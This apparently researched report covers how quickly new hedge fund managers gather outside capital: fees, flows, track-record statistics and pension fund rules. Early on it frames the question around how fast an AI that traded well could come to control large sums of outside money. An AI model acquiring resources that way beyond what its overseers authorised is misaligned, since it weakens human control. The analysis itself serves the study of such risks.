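# How quickly new investment managers gather outside capital on a genuine track record

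## How a new manager comes to run other people's money

An investment manager is a person or firm that invests other people's money for a fee. Many managers who try to beat the market work through a hedge fund, a private pool of capital open only to institutions and wealthy individuals. The law restricts how mutual funds invest because they can sell shares to the public. Hedge funds have more freedom to borrow heavily, bet on falling prices and trade derivatives (contracts whose value depends on that of another asset).

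How long does it take a skilled manager with a good track record to raise large sums from outside investors? A track record here means a dated history of returns earned with real money. The answer matters for AI because a system that traded well could control large sums much sooner by investing outsiders' money than by compounding a small stake of its own. How much sooner would depend on how quickly those outsiders agreed to invest.

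### The fund, its investors and its fees

A hedge fund usually involves two legal entities. The fund itself holds the money and is often a limited partnership, in which investors can lose no more than they put in. A separate management company employs the traders, chooses the investments and receives the fees. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, US law defines a private fund as an issuer of securities that would count as an investment company, the category that includes mutual funds, if it were not exempt. The usual exemptions cover funds with at most 100 owners and funds whose owners are all large investors. Private equity funds, which buy whole companies and hold them for years, are also private funds, but trading skill shows up mainly in hedge funds.

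Outside firms do much of the work that supports the trading. A prime broker lends the fund money and securities. An administrator keeps the list of investors and calculates what the fund is worth, usually once a month. The administrator matters a good deal to a new manager because investors can more easily believe a record calculated by an independent firm than one calculated by the manager alone.

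The most important investors are allocators, organisations that place money with outside managers. They include pension funds, university endowments, insurers, sovereign wealth funds (which invest a state's money), family offices (which invest one rich family's money) and funds of funds (which pool their clients' money and spread it over many managers). *GLOBAL HEDGE FUND INDUSTRY CAPITAL SURGES PAST HISTORIC $5 TRILLION MILESTONE*, from the Chicago industry tracker HFR, lists institutions, individuals, pensions, family offices and sovereign wealth funds among the sources of new money at the end of 2025. A family office may need only one person's consent to invest, while a public pension fund may need a consultant's report and a board vote.

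Managers charge two fees. The management fee is a yearly percentage of the assets, due whether the fund gains or loses. The performance fee is a share of the profit, and most funds charge it only on gains above the previous peak value of an investor's stake, so that investors don't pay twice for the same gains. Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund launches drop 40% in Q2 as liquidations nearly halve* (2026) reports HFR's averages for the second quarter of 2026 as 1.32% for the management fee and 15.74% for the performance fee. Funds that opened in that quarter charged 1.26% and 17.5%.

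Suppose a $100m fund on those newer terms gains 20% before fees. The management fee is $1.26m, and the performance fee is 17.5% of the remaining $18.74m gain, or about $3.28m, which leaves investors with a return of roughly 15.5%. A $10m fund with the same result earns its manager about $454,000. In a flat year the manager earns only $126,000, hardly enough to pay for an office and a compliance officer. Black and Rzepczynski warn in *The Art of Due Diligence, Part II* that investors who push a new manager for a discount may raise their own risk, because the manager needs the fees to pay for the staff and systems those investors demand.

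Investors can put money into a fund or take it out only on fixed dates. A typical fund accepts new investors on the first day of each month, at the value the administrator calculates for the end of the previous month. Withdrawals are often slower. The fund may allow them monthly, quarterly or yearly, commonly after one to three months' notice, and some funds add a lock-up, a period in which an investor may not withdraw. Fixed entry dates delay even an investor who is ready to commit. If the administrator finishes the March valuation in the middle of April, an investor who sees an excellent result and decides to invest that day still waits until May 1.

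Some large clients prefer a separately managed account (SMA), which the manager trades but the client owns and can close. A manager can therefore run more money than its fund holds. The SEC's *Private Fund Statistics* for the first quarter of 2025 list 545 of 9,822 hedge funds as having managed accounts that run in parallel.

### Growth by returns and growth by inflow

Assets under management (AUM) are the money a manager invests for clients and itself. They change for two reasons only, and one line of arithmetic covers both:

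*next year's assets = this year's assets × (1 + return) + net inflow*

The return is measured after fees. Net inflow is new money from investors minus withdrawals, and it can be negative. In the formula, the inflow arrives at the end of the year, so it earns nothing until the following year.

Two imaginary funds each start with $100m and grow about tenfold. Fund A returns 50% a year and attracts $18m a year from investors, while Fund B returns 10% a year and attracts $262m a year.

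| End of year | Fund A (50% return, $18m inflow) | Fund B (10% return, $262m inflow) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $100m | $100m |
| 1 | $168m | $372m |
| 2 | $270m | $671m |
| 3 | $423m | $1,000m |
| 4 | $653m | |
| 5 | $997m | |

Fund A grew by $897m over five years, with $90m coming from investors and $807m from investment gains. Fund B grew by about the same amount in two fewer years, on a fifth of the annual return, because its investors added $786m. Its gains supplied about $114m. Without new money from investors, Fund A would have taken a little under six years to grow tenfold, and Fund B just over 24.

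Both funds grew tenfold, but only Fund B persuaded many people to invest. Any measure of how fast a track record attracts capital has to exclude investment gains.

Published figures often separate investment gains from new money. In the second quarter of 2026, the hedge fund industry's assets rose by $409.3bn, the largest quarterly gain on record. Knab (2026), in *Largest quarterly asset gain in hedge fund history lifts industry to $5.6tn*, attributes $364bn of the rise, nearly nine-tenths, to investment gains and $45.2bn to inflow. In the next quarter, funds lost $27.4bn on their investments, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund assets edge to record $5.64tn* (2026), and total assets rose slightly only because investors added $34.5bn.

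A single firm's growth can be split the same way. Man Group, a large listed manager, grew from $227.6bn to $253.6bn in the first half of 2026. Portfolio Adviser's *Man Group reaches record $253.6bn in assets* (2026) attributes the rise to $19.8bn of performance and $7.1bn of net inflow. Together these exceed the actual increase by $0.9bn, presumably because of currency movements and similar adjustments.

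When a firm does not publish how much of its growth came from performance, its returns can be used to estimate the most that performance could have added. AQR, a US firm that trades on quantitative models, nearly doubled its hedge fund assets in 2025 by adding more than $50bn, according to With Intelligence's *Billion Dollar Club* (2026), a ranking of firms that run at least $1bn. The AQR strategies it mentions returned between 16.8% and 24.4%. Even if every dollar had earned 24.4%, performance would have increased assets by only about a quarter. Most of the rise must have come from elsewhere, and With Intelligence's sources describe significant net inflows.

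Managers sometimes turn money away. Bridgewater, one of the largest hedge fund firms, reportedly restricted new investment in its main fund in 2025 and gave some assets back to protect returns. Every strategy has a capacity, the amount of money beyond which its own trading costs wipe out the excess return.

### The industry a newcomer enters

HFR put the world's hedge fund assets at a record $5.64tn at the end of September 2026. In mid-2026, HFR's total was $5.63tn, while With Intelligence's was $4.63tn (Knab, 2026, *Hedge funds rebound with 4.95% Q2 gain*). The two data companies disagree far more about flows. For the first half of 2026, With Intelligence counted $13.4bn of inflow, while HFR's figures imply about $90bn. Industry totals are probably accurate to within about a fifth, but flow figures are better evidence of where money is going than of how much is moving.

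Borrowing causes another, larger discrepancy. Gross assets include what a fund buys with borrowed money, while net assets are what belongs to investors. In the first quarter of 2025 the SEC counted $12.6tn of gross hedge fund assets against $5.4tn net. The gap is widest at multistrategy firms, which spread capital over many separate trading teams. The research company PivotalPath calculated that the ten largest held about $2.2tn in gross assets at the end of 2025 on $360bn of investors' capital (*PivotalPath Found the Ten Largest Multistrategy Hedge Funds Run About $2.2 Trillion*, 2026). Only the net figure shows how much money a manager has raised from others. This distinction matters for Situational Awareness, the fastest recent case.

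A few hundred firms manage most of the money. With Intelligence counted 579 firms with more than $1bn each at the end of 2025. Together they ran $4.05tn, about 88% of its estimate for the industry, and those above $10bn held 60% of that $4.05tn. Black and Rzepczynski, using HFR data for the end of 2020, wrote that nearly 60% of firms had less than $250m each and together controlled less than 3% of the assets. Those figures are old, but nothing since suggests that the small firms have caught up.

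New money has been following the old. HFR's figures for net inflow by size of firm are lopsided in 2025 and more so in 2026:

| Firm's assets | Net inflow, 2025 | Net inflow, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over $5bn | $101.4bn | $113.7bn |
| $1bn to $5bn | $7.8bn | $8.0bn |
| Under $1bn | $6.6bn | $2.4bn |

The smallest firms' share fell from nearly 6% to about 2%, partly because investors' minimum investment sizes and ownership caps can rule out small funds. Black and Rzepczynski give the example of an investor who places at least $125m at a time and refuses to own more than a quarter of any fund. Such an investor cannot consider a fund smaller than $500m, however good its returns. Weak demand does not explain the fall. In January 2026 Goldman Sachs' *2026 Hedge Fund Industry Outlook* found that almost half of the allocators in its survey planned to put more into hedge funds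 that year, and that only 4% planned to cut back.

A single newcomer could raise more than these totals, though. They are net, so withdrawals from struggling small firms offset money that went to promising ones. A small firm that does very well also leaves the bottom row once it passes $1bn.

New funds still keep opening. HFR's *HEDGE FUND LAUNCHES, LIQUIDATIONS RISE TO BEGIN VOLATILE 2026* (2026) reports 561 launches in 2025, the most since 2021, and 287 closures. The first quarter of 2026 had 166 launches and 129 closures. In the second quarter, launches fell to 100 and closures to 70, Hedgeweek reported in October. HFR's president, Kenneth Heinz, read the figures as a sign that emerging managers were finding it harder to raise money while investors favoured large, established firms.

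Fund counts can overstate the number of firms, because one firm can run dozens of legal entities. The 9,822 hedge funds in the SEC's data belong to only 1,830 advisers, counting only registered advisers with at least $150m in private funds. *What Do We Know About Institutional-Quality Hedge Funds?* (Brown, Lundblad and Volckmann, 2025) reports 51 separate entities in the US filings of Bridgewater, a firm commonly associated with three main funds. Many such entities are feeder funds, which collect money and pass it to a central fund, or "funds-of-one", which have a single investor. The firm is therefore usually a better unit than the fund for studying how managers grow.

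### Three starting positions

A new fund's size on its first day depends heavily on who its manager was the day before.

An unknown manager starts trading with a little money, perhaps from savings and friends, and no track record. Allocators have no earlier reason to trust the manager, so any capital they later provide depends on the record built since then and on what they learn by checking the business.

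When a known manager leaves a famous firm to start a new one, allocators may already have watched their results for a decade, and some will promise money before the new firm has made a trade. If the count starts on the first day of trading, such a manager can appear to raise a billion dollars instantly, because it leaves out the years they spent building a track record at the previous firm.

An established firm that opens a new fund can raise money from its existing clients. These clients have already examined the firm's controls, their lawyers know its documents, and its sales staff know whom to call. Even with no record of its own, the new fund may fill quickly because of the records of the firm's older funds.

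Combining these cases produces averages that match no actual manager. Suppose ten funds open in the same month. Nine belong to unknown managers and hold $30m each after a year, while the tenth belongs to a well-known trader and opened with $2bn. The average is $227m, more than seven times what each unknown manager has.

Published data routinely mix them. HFR counts fund launches, so its figure presumably includes new funds from old firms as well as the first funds of new ones. Black and Rzepczynski point out that the label "emerging manager" has no strict definition: some investors apply it to anyone with less than three years of returns, others to anyone below a certain size, and the person in charge may have spent decades investing elsewhere. A survey of emerging managers can therefore include both a star who has just resigned from a large firm and someone no allocator has heard of.

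An AI whose only credential was its returns would start in the same position as an unknown manager, unless an established firm lent it its name. Investors have almost nothing but the new record by which to judge an unknown manager, and a few good months could easily be luck.

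## How long a record must be before it shows skill

The number of good months needed to rule out luck depends on how steady the returns are. A fund that earns 1% every month looks skilled much sooner than one that swings between gains of 12% and losses of 10%, although both average 1%. Investors usually measure this with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average annual return above cash divided by the annual volatility of that return. Volatility is the standard deviation, roughly how far returns typically are from their average. A fund that beats cash by 10% a year with a volatility of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

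### The square-root rule

Suppose a fund beats cash by *m* a year on average, its volatility is *s*, and one year's return has no bearing on the next. After *y* years, the average return an investor has seen will differ from the true average by chance, typically by about *s*/√*y*. Dividing the average by this error gives the t-statistic:

*t = m ÷ (s/√y) = (m/s) × √y = Sharpe ratio × √years*

A manager who can do no better than cash will have a t-statistic above 1.645 only one time in 20. An investor who wants 95% confidence that a manager can beat cash therefore needs (1.645 ÷ annual Sharpe ratio)² years of returns. The test is one-sided because the investor isn't looking for managers who do reliably worse than cash.

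| Sharpe ratio | Years to reach 95% confidence | Years for a four-in-five chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A three-year record passes this test if its Sharpe ratio is at least 0.95. Three years is far too short for a ratio of 0.5 to pass, and about ten times longer than the test requires for a ratio of 3.

The middle column assumes that the record shows exactly the ratio in the first column. A manager whose true ratio is 1 will do worse than that about half the time, and so has only an even chance of passing after 2.7 years. The last column allows for this. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists ignoring this problem as one of five common errors in reading Sharpe ratios. (López de Prado runs quantitative research at the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund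 and therefore an allocator.) In a worked example from Quantpedia's *Are Currently Used Significance Levels for Investment Strategies Too Strict?*, the usual 5% test misses more than 71% of strategies whose true ratio is below 1. In that example, accepting a false positive rate of about 30% best balances false positives against missed strategies.

The waits become very long for managers who are only slightly better than the market. Price Action Lab's *Track Record Length For Determining Fund Manager Skill* repeats an example from the finance professor Kenneth French, in which a manager who beats the market by 5% a year with a volatility of 20% needs a 64-year record to show skill. The square-root rule gives the same figure if the investor requires a t-statistic of 2, since (2 ÷ 0.25)² = 64. With a t-statistic of 1.645, the wait would be 43 years, which is still longer than most careers.

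### Skewed returns and the minimum track record length

The square-root rule works best when returns follow a bell curve. Hedge fund returns often don't. López de Prado and Lewis (2018), in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods*, point to studies that found substantial negative skewness, meaning that the extreme months are more often losses than gains, and fat tails, meaning that extreme months come more often than a bell curve would predict. Both make a Sharpe ratio less certain. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, allow for them in a formula for the minimum track record length:

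*n = 1 + [1 − g·S + ((k − 1)/4)·S²] × [z ÷ (S − B)]²*

- *n* is the number of returns needed, in months if the returns are monthly.
- *S* is the observed Sharpe ratio per period, so an annual ratio of 1 becomes 1/√12, or 0.289, for monthly returns.
- *B* is the ratio the manager has to beat, on the same scale. It is zero if the investor only wants to know whether there is any skill.
- *g* is the skewness, which is zero for a bell curve and negative when the extreme returns are mostly losses.
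- *k* is the kurtosis, a measure of fat tails, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme returns are more common.
- *z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence.

If the annual ratio is 1 and returns follow a bell curve, the first bracket is 1.042 and the square of the second is 32.5, so *n* is about 35 months. With a skewness of −0.72 and a kurtosis of 5.78, the first bracket rises to 1.307 and *n* rises to about 43 months.

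López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, gives the results in years for a wide range of ratios, using the same skewness and kurtosis:

| Annual Sharpe ratio | Daily returns, bell curve | Monthly returns, bell curve | Monthly returns, skewed with fat tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.83 | 11.02 | 12.30 |
| 1 | 2.71 | 2.90 | 3.62 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

Using daily instead of monthly returns barely shortens the time an ordinary manager needs to show skill. There are about 21 times as many daily returns, but each is much noisier relative to its average. Skewness and fat tails matter more at higher Sharpe ratios because the formula multiplies skewness by *S* and the fat-tail term by *S*². Together they lengthen the time needed by about 12% at a ratio of 0.5 and by 68% at a ratio of 3, where a manager still needs only ten months.

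The same formula can be turned around to give the confidence that a record of a given length supports. The result is the probabilistic Sharpe ratio:

*confidence = Z[ (S − B) × √(n − 1) ÷ √(1 − g·S + ((k − 1)/4)·S²) ]*

Here *Z* converts a number of standard deviations into the share of a bell curve that lies below it. López de Prado applies it to a fund with two years of monthly returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59. If the returns followed a bell curve, confidence that the true ratio is above zero would be 98.2%. But the fund's skewness is −2.4 and its kurtosis is 10.2, which lowers that confidence to 91.3%, below the usual standard. A third year with the same statistics would raise it to 95.3%.

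Many allocators will want more than a ratio above zero, because they can already invest in funds with a higher one. By López de Prado's figures, HFR's broad hedge fund index had a ratio of about 1. To show that a new manager beats 1, a monthly record with a ratio of 2 must run for 3.2 years if returns follow a bell curve, and 5.0 years with the skewed returns. A record with a ratio of 3 must run for 1.0 and 1.8 years, respectively.

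### The luckiest of a thousand managers

All these waiting times assume that the investor chose the manager before seeing any results. Allocators mostly search a database for good records first and then ask whether the best ones reflect skill, but the best of many records is likely to be a lucky one.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for how lucky. If *N* managers have no skill and trade independently for *y* years, the best annual Sharpe ratio among them will on average be

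*best by luck ≈ [0.423 × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))] ÷ √y*

where *e* is 2.718 and *Z*⁻¹ reverses *Z*, turning a share of the bell curve back into a number of standard deviations. For 1,000 managers the two values of *Z*⁻¹ are 3.09 and 3.38, and the bracket comes to about 3.26. Dividing by √3 gives 1.88. So the best three-year record among 1,000 managers without skill will show a Sharpe ratio of nearly 1.9. Seen alone, that record would look overwhelming, since a given manager without skill has only about one chance in 1,800 of matching it. About 50 of the 1,000 would also pass the ordinary 95% test.

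The best ratio that luck alone is likely to produce rises slowly with the number of managers and falls steadily as the record lengthens. Among a million managers without skill, the best three-year record would show a ratio of only 2.8, while the best one-year record among just 1,000 such managers would show nearly 3.3. A ratio of 3 over one year could therefore easily be the luckiest record in a large database, but the same ratio over three years would be surprising even in a database of a million.

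Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for selection by raising the hurdle *B* in the probabilistic Sharpe ratio to the best ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce, given the number of attempts and how widely their results vary. In an example from López de Prado (2015), *Advances in Quantitative Meta-Strategies*, an analyst tries 100 independent strategies and picks one with an annual ratio of 2.5 over five years of daily returns. The 100 ratios have a variance of one half, so the best ratio expected from luck is about 1.8. With a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.90, so the strategy fails a test that requires 0.95. It would have passed if the analyst had stopped after 46 attempts.

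For the 1,000 managers, a three-year record would need a Sharpe ratio of about 2.8 to reach a deflated score of 0.95. This standard is very strict because the manager must beat the best record expected from luck alone by a further margin for error. If none of the 1,000 had any skill, the best of them would meet it in only about one in 2,000 such searches. An investor willing to be fooled in one search in 20 could accept a t-statistic of about 3.9. A manager with a ratio of 3 reaches that in 20 months, and one with a ratio of 5 in about seven. Corrections of this kind mark down low ratios more than high ones, as does a similar method described by CFA Institute (2016), the "haircut" Sharpe ratio.

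The correction works only if the investor knows how many attempts there were. An allocator can count the funds in a database but can't see the strategies a manager tried and dropped. The problem is worst for backtests, simulations of how a strategy would have done in the past, because a researcher can run thousands in an afternoon. Bailey and colleagues calculate that trying ten versions of a worthless strategy on one year of data should produce one with a ratio of 1.57. Nobody can rerun a record earned with real money, which is a large part of its value. But a firm could still open 20 small accounts and show investors only the best one, so allocators have reason to ask for the records of every account the manager has run.

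### How likely is it that the manager has skill?

A 95% test gives the chance that a manager with no skill would produce such a good record. The chance that the manager is skilled, given the record, also depends on how common skill is among managers. Passing the test therefore does not mean there is a 95% chance that the manager is skilled. López de Prado and colleagues also list this confusion among their five errors.

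Nobody knows that share, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose 1% of new managers are exceptional, with a true Sharpe ratio of 3, another 10% are good, with a ratio of 1, and the remaining 89% have no skill. An allocator finds a manager with an observed ratio of exactly 3. Over *y* years, the observed ratio scatters around the true one with a standard deviation of about 1/√*y*, so each group's weight is its share of managers multiplied by exp(−*y* × gap²/2), where the gap is the difference between 3 and the group's true ratio. After one year the weights are 0.0100 for exceptional, 0.0135 for good and 0.0099 for no skill. Dividing each weight by their total gives the second row of the table.

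| Length of a record with a ratio of 3 | Exceptional | Good | No skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7% | 26% | 67% |
| 1 year | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 2 years | 84% | 15% | 1% |
| 3 years | 98% | 2% | under 1% |

After six months, the manager is probably lucky, even though the record easily passes the simple test. After a year, the manager is most likely good and has had a very good year. By the end of the second year, there is little doubt that the manager is skilled, and the third year doesn't add much evidence.

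The result is sensitive to the first assumption. If only one manager in 1,000 is exceptional, the chance that this manager is exceptional is 34% after two years and 80% after three. The chance of at least some skill, however, is 96% after two years. An allocator who would accept a good manager can therefore invest sooner than one who wants an exceptional manager.

### Risks that good returns can hide

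Even when a record rules out luck, investing with the manager may not be safe. The most serious problem is a strategy that earns small, steady gains and occasionally suffers a very large loss. For example, a manager who sells insurance against a market crash collects premiums month after month, then takes a large loss when the market crashes.

A fund could have a 98% chance each month of beating cash by about 1% and a 2% chance of losing 50%. It would lose slightly on average, because 0.98 × 1% is less than 0.02 × 50%. Yet it would have a 48% chance (0.98³⁶) of getting through three years without the large loss. If it did, and its ordinary monthly returns had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, its annualized Sharpe ratio over those years would be about 7.

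No formula based on the returns can detect this. The minimum track record length increases with negative skewness, but the skewness is calculated from the record, and a record without the crash shows none. A very high ratio should probably make an investor more suspicious. A ratio of 7 over three years is too high to attribute to luck, which leaves real skill, a hidden risk or returns that are not what they seem. Waiting is a slow way to tell these apart, since another three years would expose only about half of the funds that survived the first three. Examining what the fund owns and estimating what it would lose in a crash could distinguish them in weeks.

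Outdated valuations can also make a fund's record look better than it is. If a fund holds assets that rarely trade, its monthly valuations may lag behind the market, so part of one month's loss appears in the next and the returns look smoother than they are. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, showed that multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 does not in general give the correct annual ratio. If the correlation between one month's return and the next is 0.3, and shrinks by the same factor with each additional month between returns, this method overstates the annual ratio by about a third. This is a concern when a fund full of private loans reports a high ratio. It matters much less for a fund that trades large listed stocks, whose prices anyone can check.

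A short record may also cover only one kind of market. Two years of excellent returns contain hundreds of daily observations, but if they all come from a boom, they don't show how the manager performs in other conditions. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives the uncertainty of the Sharpe ratio when calm and turbulent periods come in clusters, as they do in real markets. Porcu told KUST Review that it is a mistake to treat this uncertainty as the same in all market conditions.

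An investor should worry less about a change in conditions if the manager made thousands of small, unrelated trades, with little exposure to the market as a whole, than if most of the profit came from a single theme. Both managers could show a ratio of 3. Waiting longer helps only if conditions change in the meantime, which can take years.

Many new managers build their records on very little money. Someone who has run $5m very well may be unable to run $500m the same way, because larger orders move prices against the manager. This is probably especially true of managers with very high ratios, who often exploit small and short-lived mispricings. Ten years of trading $5m give hardly more evidence about $500m than one year does. An investor would learn more by comparing the size of the manager's orders with trading volume in their markets, or by adding money in steps.

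### Why three years?

The usual standard, a three-year live record, ignores most of these distinctions. According to Hoffstein, in *Are Three-Year Track Records Meaningful?*, many advisers will invest only with managers who have a record that long, and some platforms will not list a fund without one. Hoffstein suspects that the standard came from a misapplied statistical rule of thumb. That rule may be the common advice to collect at least 30 observations, since three years provide 36 monthly returns. The advice ignores how large the returns are relative to their volatility.

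Investors still have good reason to set a demanding standard, especially if hundreds of other managers are asking for the same money. López de Prado and Lewis point out that investors who back a false strategy lose money, while those who turn down a good one lose only an opportunity. Managers have the opposite incentive because they share in gains but not in losses.

López de Prado notes that competition wears away profitable patterns once others find them, so an investor who waits three years may miss the best returns. If a manager's ratio is near 1, an investor has little choice but to wait, because the returns take about three years to stand out from luck. A manager with a ratio of 3 needs about 20 months, even after allowing for selection among 1,000 others, and one with a ratio of 5 needs about seven months. Sampling error therefore explains a little over half of a three-year wait at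 a ratio of 3, but only about a fifth of it at a ratio of 5. Above a ratio of about 3.2, custom and caution about hidden risks explain more of the wait than sampling error does.

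## What allocators require and how long they take to decide

Private allocators rarely publish their rules, but public pension funds do. Their policies and search notices show where the three-year custom applies, how strict it is, and who can get around it.

### The three-year rule on paper

When New Jersey's pension fund for police and firefighters, PFRSNJ, looked for a manager to buy small companies' shares in emerging markets, it required at least three years of returns in that strategy and five years of serving institutions. Other allocators use three years to help define a new manager. The New York City Comptroller's *Emerging Managers Program* accepts hedge fund firms that have less than $1bn, a record shorter than three years, or both. *Diversity in the Management of Investments* (2022), from the California teachers' pension fund, CalSTRS, includes a record of three years or less in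 its definition of an emerging manager.

Financial advisers encounter the three-year rule in their software. Fi360 (2019) scores investments on nine criteria, including length of track record and assets. According to 401(k) Specialist's *5 Critical Factors To Consider in Fiduciary Accounts*, the score requires three years of live returns. A younger fund has no score, so an adviser who sorts by score won't see it. The article argues that three years should be a guiding principle, not a hard rule. Fund ratings that begin at 36 months probably have a similar effect.

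The Massachusetts pension regulator, PERAC, tells retirement boards to set minimum assets and record lengths with the help of their consultants. It says these standards should at least establish that a firm is a going concern, judged by its asset growth as well as its management. A high Sharpe ratio doesn't show that a business will last, which may be why pension funds don't offer a shorter wait to managers with steadier returns.

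Some pension funds require more than a three-year record. CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the US, asks for five years from a stock manager and ten years of history from a bond firm (*Public Investment Manager Opportunities*). Boston's city pension fund has relaxed its requirements for funds of hedge funds. In 2011 candidates had to have $600m and a three-year record (Dumlao, *State*, 2011). In the 2024 notice from the fund's consultant, NEPC (2024), both minimums became preferences, although the preferred size rose to $700m.

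Many pension funds also run separate programmes for emerging managers, partly because they know their ordinary rules exclude some qualified ones. In LAFPP's *Emerging Managers Policy* (2023), the board of the Los Angeles fire and police pension fund acknowledges that minimums for size and experience have excluded managers it would otherwise have thought qualified. LACERS's *EIM Policy Highlights* (2021) summarises a similar programme at the pension fund for the city's other employees. Pennsylvania wrote a programme for school employees' pensions into law, and *§ 8544* of the Pennsylvania Statutes (2026) sets out the entry criteria. The Massachusetts state pension fund, MassPRIM, approved a $500m programme for emerging hedge funds in August 2018, according to the news site Alpha Maven.

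| Allocator and search | Record required | Minimum assets | Ceiling on the allocator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalPERS, any stock manager | 5 years for both firm and strategy | $3bn in the firm, $500m in the strategy | – |
| PFRSNJ, emerging-market shares | 3 years in the strategy | $1bn in the firm, $300m in the strategy | – |
| Boston, funds of hedge funds, 2024 | 3 years preferred | $700m preferred | 50% for all Massachusetts public funds together |
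| LACERS, emerging managers | Firm 1 year old, portfolio manager 5 years | $50m in the strategy | 20% |
| LAFPP, emerging managers | Firm 1 year old, portfolio manager 5 years' experience | $30m from institutions, $10m of it in the strategy | 50% |
| Pennsylvania school employees, emerging managers | 5 years for firm, portfolio manager or both combined | – | – |
| MassPRIM, emerging hedge funds, 2018 | More than 18 months | – | – |

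Most of these rules cover managers of ordinary stock and bond portfolios as well as, or instead of, hedge funds. Some firms that count as "emerging" are also large. MassPRIM set the cutoff at $500m, LACERS at $2bn and LAFPP at $3bn, while most hedge fund firms have less than $250m.

The emerging-manager programmes relax their requirements for the firm's age much more than those for the manager's track record. LACERS will consider a firm that is only six months old if most of its senior people left another firm together. But it still requires a verifiable five-year record from the portfolio manager, and the last three years must follow the Global Investment Performance Standards, a voluntary code for calculating and presenting returns. Pennsylvania lets a manager combine records from an old firm and a new one. A well-known trader who resigns from a large firm can meet these conditions within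 months, but an unknown manager with only one brilliant year cannot. That manager would, however, be close to the 18 months MassPRIM requires.

A few rules leave room for judgement. *Section 8547* of the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes (2020) lets staff hire an "exceptional investment manager" who falls outside the criteria if they give the board specific reasons and the board agrees. CalPERS lets managers who don't meet its minimums send a proposal directly. Texas TRS, the state's teachers' pension fund, looks for a record that clearly belongs to the manager, but its *Emerging Manager Program* states no minimum number of years.

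The firms allocators hire can be much older than the minimum they set. MassPRIM's minimum was 18 months, but Alpha Maven reported that the first three firms it hired dated from 2009, 2012 and 2013, which made them between five and nine years old.

### What allocators told AIMA

The best recent evidence from allocators suggests that few still follow the three-year rule. The Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA), the hedge fund industry's trade body, surveyed 180 managers and 50 allocators in the first half of 2026 with Marex, a broker that serves hedge funds. In AIMA's *Emerging Manager Survey 2026* (2026), 54% of the allocators would consider a fund with less than a year of returns. Another 4% wanted one year, 30% wanted one to three years, and 12% wanted more than three. On average, they required 1.27 years of returns and a fund of at least $94m, compared with $151m in 2022.

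The make-up of the sample explains much of the contrast. Nearly four-fifths of the 50 allocators were funds of funds or family offices, and only about 11 were pension funds, sovereign wealth funds, endowments or other investors. AIMA also drew its sample from allocators who already invest in newer managers, which excluded institutions that never do. The average gives each respondent equal weight, so a family office that writes $5m cheques counts as much as a pension fund that writes $100m cheques. Only 30% of the respondents had $1bn or more in hedge funds.

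The average of 1.27 years depends on the number of years assigned to each answer. It comes out exactly if "less than one year" counts as six months, "one to three" as two years and "more than three" as three years. If the allocators in the last group wanted five years, the average would be 1.5. With 50 respondents, the margin of error is about a quarter of a year either way. The averages were 1.40 years in 2022 and 1.52 in 2024, so it is too early to call the latest drop a trend.

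The average minimum fund size fell mainly because fewer respondents had very high minimums. The share of allocators who would consider a fund under $50m changed little, from about half in 2022 to 49% in 2024 and 54% in 2026. In 2022, 8% of respondents wanted at least $500m, and if AIMA counted them at $750m, the middle of their band, they accounted for about $60m of the $151m average. A few such respondents joining or leaving the survey could move the average by tens of millions of dollars.

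Survey answers also don't commit allocators to investing. AIMA asked how small a fund allocators would "consider", and 72% would consider one below $100m. Yet firms with less than $1bn received only about 2% of the industry's net inflow in the first nine months of 2026, according to HFR. Both can be true because an allocator can meet 50 small funds, hire one and give it $10m, then add $200m to a firm it has known for years. In Hedgeweek's *The Great Manager Hunt* (2025), a survey of more than 90 allocators, 40% were mainly looking for new hedge fund managers and 13% were mainly adding to existing ones, but a manager who is new to an allocator may have been in business for 20 years.

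Hedgeweek interpreted the 2026 survey results to mean that allocators were accepting younger and smaller funds without becoming less rigorous. This seems about right for family offices and funds of funds. For pension funds, the published rules are better evidence than the survey.

AIMA also found that managers needed to run an average of $82.9m in 2026 before their fees covered their costs, up from $70.1m in 2024. It attributed the rise mainly to firms hiring more staff to satisfy investors, but it had also widened the survey to include firms managing $500m to $1bn. These made up 15% of respondents and needed $148.2m on average. Without them, the average is about $71m, so the wider sample could account for almost all of the increase. AIMA's *Alive&Kicking* (2017) put the breakeven size at about $86m, so the longer history doesn't show a rise either.

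Firms with less than $100m under management break even at an average of $57.4m in assets. At their average management fee of 1.36%, a firm that size earns about $780,000 a year in management fees, which has to support an average staff of 6.1. The founders presumably pay themselves little or count on performance fees. Larger managers interviewed for AIMA's *Making it Big* (2018) advised newcomers to have enough money to survive two or three years below an efficient size. A manager who cannot afford that may have to close before the track record is long enough to attract investors.

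Among funds more than five years old, 28% still had less than $100m in 2026, down from 56% in 2024. The wider sample explains little of this drop, since leaving out funds above $500m in both years still gives a fall from about two-thirds to a little over a third. However, a different set of managers answered each survey. Funds that closed while they were small could not answer, so a typical new fund's chance of getting past $100m in five years must be lower than it appears from these figures.

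### The size lock

Minimum investments and ownership caps can rule out a small fund however good its record. Large allocators set a minimum because, as many told AIMA in 2018, a small manager takes them as much work as a billion-dollar one. They cap their share so that they can leave without breaking the fund and don't suffer if other investors leave first. Together the two rules fix the smallest fund they can use:

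*smallest fund = minimum investment ÷ maximum share*

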